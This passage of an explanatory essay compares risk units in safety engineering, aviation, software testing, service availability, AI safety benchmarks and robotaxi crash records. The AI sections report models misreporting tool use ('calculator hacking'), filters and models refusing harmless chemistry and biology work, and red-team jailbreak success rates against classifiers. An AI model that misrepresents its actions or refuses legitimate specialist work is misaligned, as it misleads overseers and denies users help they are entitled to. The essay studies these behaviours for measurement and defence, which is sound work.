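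But as with the chatbot filter, the choice of denominator doesn't determine whether a particular motorist should wear a belt. Suppose that buckling up takes five seconds, that a belt halves the risk of death and that a fatal accident would shorten the motorist's life by 40 years. Wearing the belt on one trip then adds about three minutes to life expectancy. Over 40,000 trips, buckling up takes about 56 hours and adds about 2,000 hours to life expectancy. In both cases, the time gained is 36 times the time spent, even without counting injuries.

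Someone who would give up three minutes of life to avoid the discomfort of wearing a seat belt on a trip could reasonably leave it off. The lifetime figures shouldn't change that person's mind, since the discomfort also adds up over a lifetime. For most people, though, it looks like a mistake to leave the belt off because the risk per trip is tiny.

Limited attention is a good reason not to think about accidents on every trip, but a weak reason not to wear a seat belt, because a habit needs very little attention. The advertisement that Schwalm and Slovic tested used this idea, urging drivers to make "one big decision" to buckle up every time. Limited attention is a better reason to skip precautions that require fresh thought on each occasion or that guard against much rarer dangers.

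Lifetime figures can also mislead if they include only the danger. The advertisement said that one in three drivers would be seriously injured, but not how many of those injuries a belt would prevent. It also left out the time spent buckling up, which at five seconds a trip comes to more than 60 hours over a lifetime.

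## Reliability standards and tests for software and machines

### Failures per demand and per hour

In the experiments above, people reacted to whatever unit a researcher showed them. Makers of safety equipment usually have to meet a target in a unit that a standard has fixed.

The most widely applicable of these standards is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform a *safety function*, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The IEC (2010) replaced the 1998 version with a second edition, which is still in force. Voting on a third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

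The standard uses two units. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, the target is its average probability of failing dangerously on demand, meaning when something calls on it to act. If it has to act more often or works continuously, the target is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, explains that a low-demand function may sit idle for years. It gives these ranges for the four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest:

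| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

In every row, the per-demand figures are 10,000 times the hourly ones. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two columns roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year, the rate at which the standard switches units.

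Engineers find the safety integrity level that a low-demand function needs by dividing the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. If a tank overheats once in five years and its owner will accept one explosion in 1,000 years, the shutdown function may fail at most once in 200 demands, which is level 2.

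Suppose a shutdown function fails once in 1,000 demands. At one demand a year, its owner can expect one failure in 1,000 years, and the function meets level 2. At 1,000 demands a year, the owner can expect one failure a year, or one per 8,760 hours. That rate is more than ten times the highest allowed even for level 1.

This example assumes that every demand carries its own one-in-1,000 chance of failure. That could be true of a software fault triggered only by certain sensor readings, but not of a valve that rusts in place while idle. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* defines the probability of failure on demand as an average over the interval between tests, because the chance that a part has already failed grows until somebody checks it. If a valve seizes once in 500 years on average and staff test it every year, the chance that it is stuck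 at a random moment averages about 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 demands a year, the next demand would reveal a stuck valve within hours. If staff then repaired it, the valve would fail to close about once in 500 years, rather than once a year.

Hours are therefore a good unit for parts that deteriorate with time, and demands for faults that particular situations trigger.

### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

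In civil aviation, a *catastrophic failure condition* is one that would kill many people and normally destroy the aircraft. Current American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), recommends that each such condition have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit,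 or one per billion hours.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a failure with a rate of one per billion hours has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies about 100 million flight hours for the fleet. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic accidents on average over that period.

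The FAA does not accept the calculation alone. It allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and it disregards a good calculated figure if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also says the number is not a goal for the accident rate.

Engineers calculate the hourly figure by dividing the probability of a failure on an average flight by the flight's length. The website MathPages shows that this gives the correct total when the target is set in hours. A fleet that flies for H hours makes H/T flights of average length T, so a failure with probability P per flight happens PH/T times on average, or P/T times per hour.

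But a rate per flight hour can hide danger that is concentrated at takeoff and landing. Suppose a fault can strike only during landing, with a probability of 5 in a billion per flight. If the average flight lasts ten hours, the rate is 0.5 per billion hours, which meets the target. If it lasts one hour, the rate is 5 per billion hours, which does not meet the target, even though each landing is just as dangerous.

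For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggested using a rate per flight for flight-control electronics. The FAA's current guidance makes a similar exception for failures that matter only during certain phases of flight. Engineers must not average the probability of such a failure over the whole flight. They use its probability per flight as the hourly figure, so both aircraft in the example would fail the requirement.

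The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours for accident statistics, arguing that time of exposure to risk "relates best to our lives". It reports that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion target to some electric air taxis. For very short flights, a limit per hour is stricter than the same limit per flight. An air taxi that made four flights an hour, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, would have four times the risk allowed by the hourly limit.

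### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run a program n times and see no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher p would make a clean record less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. The same rule applies to hours, to miles in a driverless car and to answers from a chatbot.

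To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for 1,000 machines. If they saw one failure, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

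The wait depends on how often the program receives an input. In the next table, the hourly target stays the same and each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A program that handles one input a month can fail 26 million times as often per input as one that handles ten a second and still meet the same hourly target. Testers can also run years of the slower program's normal inputs in seconds. Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check the answers. Neither advantage applies to flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

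Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that if a program has run for some time without failing, people with no prior opinion about it should give it a 50% chance of running for that long again. They would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years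 of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

### Testing the expected pattern of use

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose a program fails on one in ten requests of an unusual kind. At one office, such requests make up 1 in 10,000, so the program fails once in 100,000 requests. At another, they make up 1 in 100, so it fails once in 1,000. Testers who copy the first office's mix have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 requests. They would then report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, but the failure rate at the second office is ten times that bound.

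Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. They add that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. When users differ, testers can at least measure the failure rate for each kind of request and combine the rates in the proportions each user expects.

Testers who want to find faults often feed a program strange or difficult inputs. This can improve the program faster, but the share of these tests it fails doesn't estimate the risk for an ordinary user.

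Per-demand rates are a natural choice for software because, as Butler and Finelli point out, programs don't wear out. A design fault is present from the start and causes a failure when a particular input arrives. If an office sends twice as many requests of the same kinds each hour, it will see twice as many failures per hour but the same number per request. Measuring a test in hours can also make it look more thorough than it was, because a program that sat idle for most of a 10,000-hour trial may have handled only a few hundred requests.

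Some software faults do depend on time. A program that slowly uses up its memory may crash after a month of continuous running, however few requests it gets. Hours since the last restart are the better unit for those faults.

### Evidence from outside the tests

If testing alone can't confirm a very low failure rate, engineers need other reasons to trust a program, such as the success of earlier projects that used the same method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92%, far too low for an aircraft.

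Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most of them give. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail on one in a million inputs and run once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program through a million test cases and found that several versions failed on the same case much more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

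Aviation software guidance at the time relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought such practice gave far less assurance than was needed. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reviews the debate. Some engineers had rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-deception. Others had used the 1993 argument to defend the existing rules, reasoning that a number should not be required if nobody could demonstrate it.

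Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups. Engineers who prefer one set of practices to another must think it makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. If the evidence supports only weak confidence in a new system, the public should know that before anyone decides to use it. This seems right, although it leaves regulators with an awkward choice between delaying a useful system and accepting a risk they can't measure.

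They also denied having set a universal limit on the reliability engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the budget. For instance, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had a target of one failure per billion demands, a hundred times stricter than that of an earlier plant, Sizewell B. At a minute per test, 3 billion clean tests would take about 5,700 years on one computer but less than six years on 1,000 computers. The main doubt would then be whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers was correct.

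Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require this measurement, and a company that only follows the standards may miss chances to reduce risk.

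According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, though it acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The standard also prescribes stricter development practices at each higher level. But in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that users of the standard still did not agree on what failure rate they could justifiably claim from following those practices.

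Engineers can combine the two sorts of evidence by estimating the chance that a program has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that inspections and mathematical proofs bear more directly on this chance than on how often a faulty program fails. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a program is free of such faults and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000 demands. A faulty program would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so passing them all raises the chance that the program is fault-free to about 99.4%. If the suspected fault caused a failure only once in a million demands, passing the same tests would barely change the 90%.

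This kind of estimate is useful for systems in long service, where even a tiny failure rate adds up. If there is a 99% chance that a program has no dangerous faults, the chance that it ever fails dangerously is at most 1%, however many hours or demands it handles.

But the 99% needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are improbable enough. A record of how programs with similar evidence later performed would be a better basis for the starting estimate than the engineers' confidence.

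### Outages by time and by request

The same choice of unit arises for online services, usually with less at stake. Suppose a service is down for one hour in a 720-hour month. Its availability by time is 719/720, or 99.86%. If that hour would normally carry 5% of the month's requests and they all fail, its availability by requests is 95%. If the outage came in the middle of the night, when requests are few, availability by requests could be higher than availability by time.

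The number of requests also depends on the outage itself, so the same hour of downtime can give different figures for availability by requests. The figure rises to 98.7% if users give up and send only a quarter of the usual number during that hour, and falls to 86.4% if their software keeps retrying and sends three times the usual number.

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google dealt with these problems in Gmail and its other office products. Google had previously reported Gmail's availability as the share of requests that succeeded. But the most active users sent about 1,000 times as many requests as the least active, so they dominated the figure. Measuring the share of time the service was up was also difficult, because a large service is almost never completely up or down. Google's contracts counted the service as down when the error rate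 exceeded 5%, so an error rate of 5.1% counted the same as one of 99%.

Their alternative, *user-uptime*, estimates how long the service worked for each user. The time between one request and the user's next counts as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. For Gmail, gaps of more than 30 minutes don't count, since the user has probably gone away. Google then divides the total uptime for all users by their total uptime plus downtime.

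Suppose one person sends 2,000 requests over eight hours and another sends 20, evenly spaced. If all of the second person's requests fail, 99% of requests still succeed, but user-uptime is only 50%. *User Uptime in Practice* (Mukherji, 2021) explains that the image-sharing company Pinterest also adopted this measure. In one of Mukherji's examples, two thirds of a user's requests succeed, but the service is up for only a quarter of the time.

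User-uptime adds up minutes, so someone active for eight hours a day counts 16 times as much as someone active for half an hour. Hauer and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that it gives each user equal weight. It also misses some of the harm when people give up. A user who gets an error at nine o'clock and doesn't try again until eleven adds no downtime, because the gap exceeds the measure's cutoff. Hauer and colleagues report that longer cutoffs made little difference to Gmail's results. User-uptime still seems a clear improvement for people who want to know how much working time they will lose.

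A single percentage doesn't show how downtime was spread out. Ten seconds of failure every hour adds up to six hours over a 90-day quarter, the same as one six-hour outage. Hauer and colleagues consider the short failures a minor nuisance because users can try again, whereas a six-hour outage could take up most of their working day. Google therefore also calculates user-uptime over windows of many lengths, which makes the long outage stand out.

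For air traffic control, by contrast, Littlewood and Strigini think frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than rare long ones. They recommend tracking the number of incidents as well as total downtime.

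## From AI test scores to harm at full scale

Developers test the safety of the AI models behind chatbots with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The usual score is the share of prompts that draw out a harmful answer, or the share that the model refuses. Both are rates per demand, like the failure probabilities in IEC 61508. But the testers choose the prompts, and their mix can be very different from what real users type.

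Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 test prompts, or 2%. If one real conversation in 10,000 contains a request like those in the test, and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of those too, a billion conversations will produce 2,000 harmful answers. If one in 100 does, they will produce 200,000. The test result is 2% in both cases, and neither total includes harmful answers to kinds of requests that nobody tested.

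*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% used a pass/fail rate as their main or only measure and 68% tested only single exchanges. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

### Weighting scores by how common each request is

Yu and colleagues propose weighting the failure rate for each kind of request by how often users make it, as testers can do for other software. Their refusal rates cover 20 models from 2023 and 2024 and come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, to estimate how often users make each kind of request.

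Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the test prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. But sexual requests made up 5.9% of WildChat messages, and violent or extremist ones only 0.8%. Per 100,000 messages, the model would therefore answer an estimated 1,150 or so sexual requests and about 120 violent or extremist ones, almost a tenfold difference.

Yu and colleagues say that this weighting preserves the ranking of the models. It does within each category, but not when the categories are added together. The next table compares Claude 3 Opus with the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models in their data. The last two columns show each model's share of unrefused prompts multiplied by the number of requests.

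| | Requests per 100,000 messages | Refusal rate, Opus | Refusal rate, Llama | Answers per 100,000 messages, Opus | Answers per 100,000 messages, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 68.8% | 80.2% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 82.8% | 79.3% | 136 | 164 |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 91.0% | 82.2% | 13 | 25 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 97.8% | 90.0% | 1 | 5 |
| All four | – | 85.1% (average) | 82.9% (average) | 2,000 | 1,368 |

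Opus looks slightly safer if each category counts equally, but its estimated exposure is 46% higher because it refused fewer of the most common requests.

These are rough estimates of exposure, and they are even less reliable as estimates of harm. AIR 2024 gives ambiguous answers a middle score, so some of the prompts that the models didn't refuse produced nothing clearly harmful. The weights are also uncertain, because *WildChat* (2024) reports more toxic messages than other chat datasets, and its users may not resemble those of another chatbot. Sexual content makes up at least 85% of both totals, although one such answer will usually do less damage than one that helps somebody plan an attack. On the other three categories, Opus is the safer model.

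Yu and colleagues also show how to convert a failure rate into money. They estimate that copyright violations would cost a service with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day, about $10,000 a year. Their inputs imply about 220 infringing answers a year and a payout every two or three years, which seems frequent for such a small service. They assumed that 0.2% of violations lead to a payout, based on the number of American copyright lawsuits per takedown notice. But a copyright owner who sends a notice has already found the violation, and few owners would see a private chatbot answer. The estimate is suitable only as an illustration of the method, which is how Yu and colleagues present it.

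The latest version of their paper applies the method to American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. For conversations about suicide attempts, it puts the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, even though both models failed to show enough empathy and understanding in 12.5% of the tests. The gap comes from assuming that ChatGPT has 59% of these users and Claude 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has about 20 times as many conversations but 14 times the potential harm, which works out to about 30% less potential harm per conversation. The total would be more useful to a health official deciding which company to contact first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

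### Replaying real conversations

A company with access to its users' conversations can avoid this weighting by testing a new model on a representative sample of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take conversations with an older model, remove the last answer from each and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use.

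Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the predictions with what happened after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2.

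For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion. By the 3/n rule, even if a sample of a million conversations contains no failures, there could still be up to about 3,000 in a billion.

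### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from test queries that came close to causing them. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that drew a safe answer in a test may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

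Their method measures this probability for each query in a small sample, then uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the sample.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million (10^−8), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 1 in 100, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 1 in 10. A test of 1,000 queries might well produce no harmful answers, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include about one that draws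 a harmful answer at least a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. The third can be high even when the first two are low, because small chances add up over many queries, as they did over the swimming pool's 40 years.

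"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method on Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability that any single query among 90,000 would produce a harmful output, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler statistical model gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

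The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. These errors matter less because most of the tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which can be so small that even a thousandfold error makes no practical difference. In a smaller test that counted a wider range of harmful answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

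The larger sets in these tests were at most about 1,000 times the size of the sample, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold jump. The sample and the larger set also came from the same source, so the tests don't show what happens when real users ask different things.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is that the sample missed a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest values won't reflect the danger. The paper also proposes training models to make their failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by a factor of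 14 to 60 in two small experiments.

Other researchers have worked on measuring the small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model altered to produce more harmful answers, then corrects for the alteration. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more precise estimates like these in the forecasts. That should reduce the noise, but it won't help with inputs missing from the sample. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, estimating such a probability first requires explicitly defining the range of inputs it covers.

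### What a safety filter costs

A company can also put a filter on its chatbot to block harmful conversations, but the filter will block some harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and the filter blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones by mistake. The chatbot then has 10,000 harmful conversations a year, and the filter wrongly blocks about a million harmless ones, or about 100 for each harmful conversation.

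The ratio is so high because the *base rate*, the share of conversations that are harmful before any filtering, is so low. If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, the same filter would wrongly block only about one conversation for every ten harmful ones.

If 1 in 1,000 conversations is wrongly blocked, a user who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of at least one wrong block in that year, while a user who has ten has a 1% chance.

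A filter may be worthwhile even if it makes 100 wrong blocks for every harmful conversation, caught or missed. If we value the annoyance of each wrong block at ten cents, the cost is $10 per harmful conversation. If the filter catches half of those conversations, the cost is $20 for each one it stops, so the filter is worthwhile if stopping one is worth more than that. Stopping help with a chemical weapon would easily be worth more than $20, but stopping a rude joke probably would not.

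The 63% figure depends on wrong blocks falling on users at random. If they all fell on 1% of users, and those users had an average number of conversations, they would lose a tenth of their conversations and everyone else would lose none. The overall loss would still be 0.1% of conversations, but the chatbot might be almost useless to, say, a chemistry teacher.

Real false alarms do seem to be concentrated in this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block information about chemical weapons. The filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but they wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

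Models can also refuse harmless specialist work without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The models that refused did so more often for toxins, so the measured detection rate changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether refusals are counted as detections or left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

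### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* report the extra refusals and computation caused by the company's first filter and its 2026 successor. The last three rows of the table apply those figures to the invented chatbot above, assuming that every extra refusal is a mistake and that each conversation costs one cent to run.

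| | First filter | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Wrong blocks per harmful conversation | 380 | 50 |
| Yearly chance of a wrong block, for 1,000 conversations | 98% | 39% |
| Computing cost per harmful conversation | $237 | about $10 |

The two refusal rates have different denominators. The first is per conversation and comes from a sample of 5,000, in which the increase was not statistically significant. The second is per query, and a conversation can contain several queries. With five queries per conversation, the successor would have a 92% chance of wrongly blocking a user at least once in 1,000 conversations, not much below the first filter's 98%.

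Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also tested their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of queries. From that baseline, the drop to 0.05% is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the successor, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

The saving in computing is much clearer. The successor needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the older design, because a check that uses very little computing screens all traffic and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a more demanding one. About one in 110 of the exchanges passed on ends in a refusal.

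The benefits are harder to express per conversation. Anthropic reports that the first filter cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. This rate is per test prompt, so it doesn't measure how many harmful conversations the filter would stop in real use.

Cunningham and colleagues report that hired testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the successor, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. The successor's rate is about a quarter as high, but if the two designs were equally strong, a result at least this favorable to the successor would still occur about 15% of the time. A rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk over a whole deployment, since one person who finds a serious weakness can use it many times or share it.

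### When a score per prompt is enough

A developer can compare two models on one kind of request by giving both the same prompts. If one model fails on 4% of them and the other on 2%, the second will produce half as many harmful answers to real requests of that kind, as long as the prompts resemble those requests and people use both models equally. This is true however common such requests are.

Test prompts often don't resemble real requests. OpenAI's standard tests use prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, which may make a new model look better than it is, because it may fail on different prompts. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The standard tests correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 of them, about as well as a coin toss, while replaying ordinary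 conversations gave the right prediction in 12.

Difficult prompts are still useful for finding faults, as difficult tests are for other software. If a model should never help with a certain task, one failure in a test is a reason to fix the model, even if almost nobody will ask for that help. OpenAI continues to use such tests for rare but severe risks.

A score per prompt is not enough to choose between models that fail on different kinds of request, as Opus and Llama did, or to decide whether a filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Both decisions also require data on what users ask, which companies mostly keep private. Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations instead of OpenAI's own. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Outside researchers can therefore get a rough idea of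 how often a model misbehaves, but they can't reliably tell whether a new model is safer than the last.

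## The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the main American operator of robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Chatbot companies mostly keep their usage data private, but Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, so outside researchers can calculate a crash rate.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years. It left out freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

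| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is almost worthless, because two crashes are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The overall result doesn't depend much on the mix of cities. If human drivers had spread their miles across the four cities as Waymo did, the difference would be 67%.

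### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. The police never hear about more than half of American crashes, including about a third of those with injuries.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all companies, which covered 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left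 the scene probably would not. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe" reportable, and counted both groups.

Driverless Waymos accounted for 372 of the 736 incidents and 64 of the 159 that the researchers counted. If the researchers had used all 372 as the numerator, Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than human drivers. With the same denominator but only the 25 incidents they felt sure about, it would have appeared to crash 88% less often.

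Counting every scrape for Waymo but not for human drivers would be unfair. Waymo would lose its whole advantage only if a reasonable person would report 139 of the 308 rejected incidents, or 45%.

Teoh and colleagues checked these judgments against mentions of police involvement in the federal reports. Across all companies, police involvement was mentioned in 16% of the rejected incidents, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Those percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 the study counted, although Teoh and colleagues took them to mean that their count was, if anything, too high. For driverless Waymos, the same percentages give about 83 crashes instead of 64, or 59% fewer per mile than human drivers. That is still a large difference, and some police may have come only because a driverless car was involved.

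### The human benchmark

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes starts from police records, like the one IIHS used, but it also adds the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Taking 68% of Waymo's figure removes the adjustment for unreported crashes and shows how much the weighting by location matters.

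| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without unreported crashes | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of more than three in San Francisco. IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below IIHS's.

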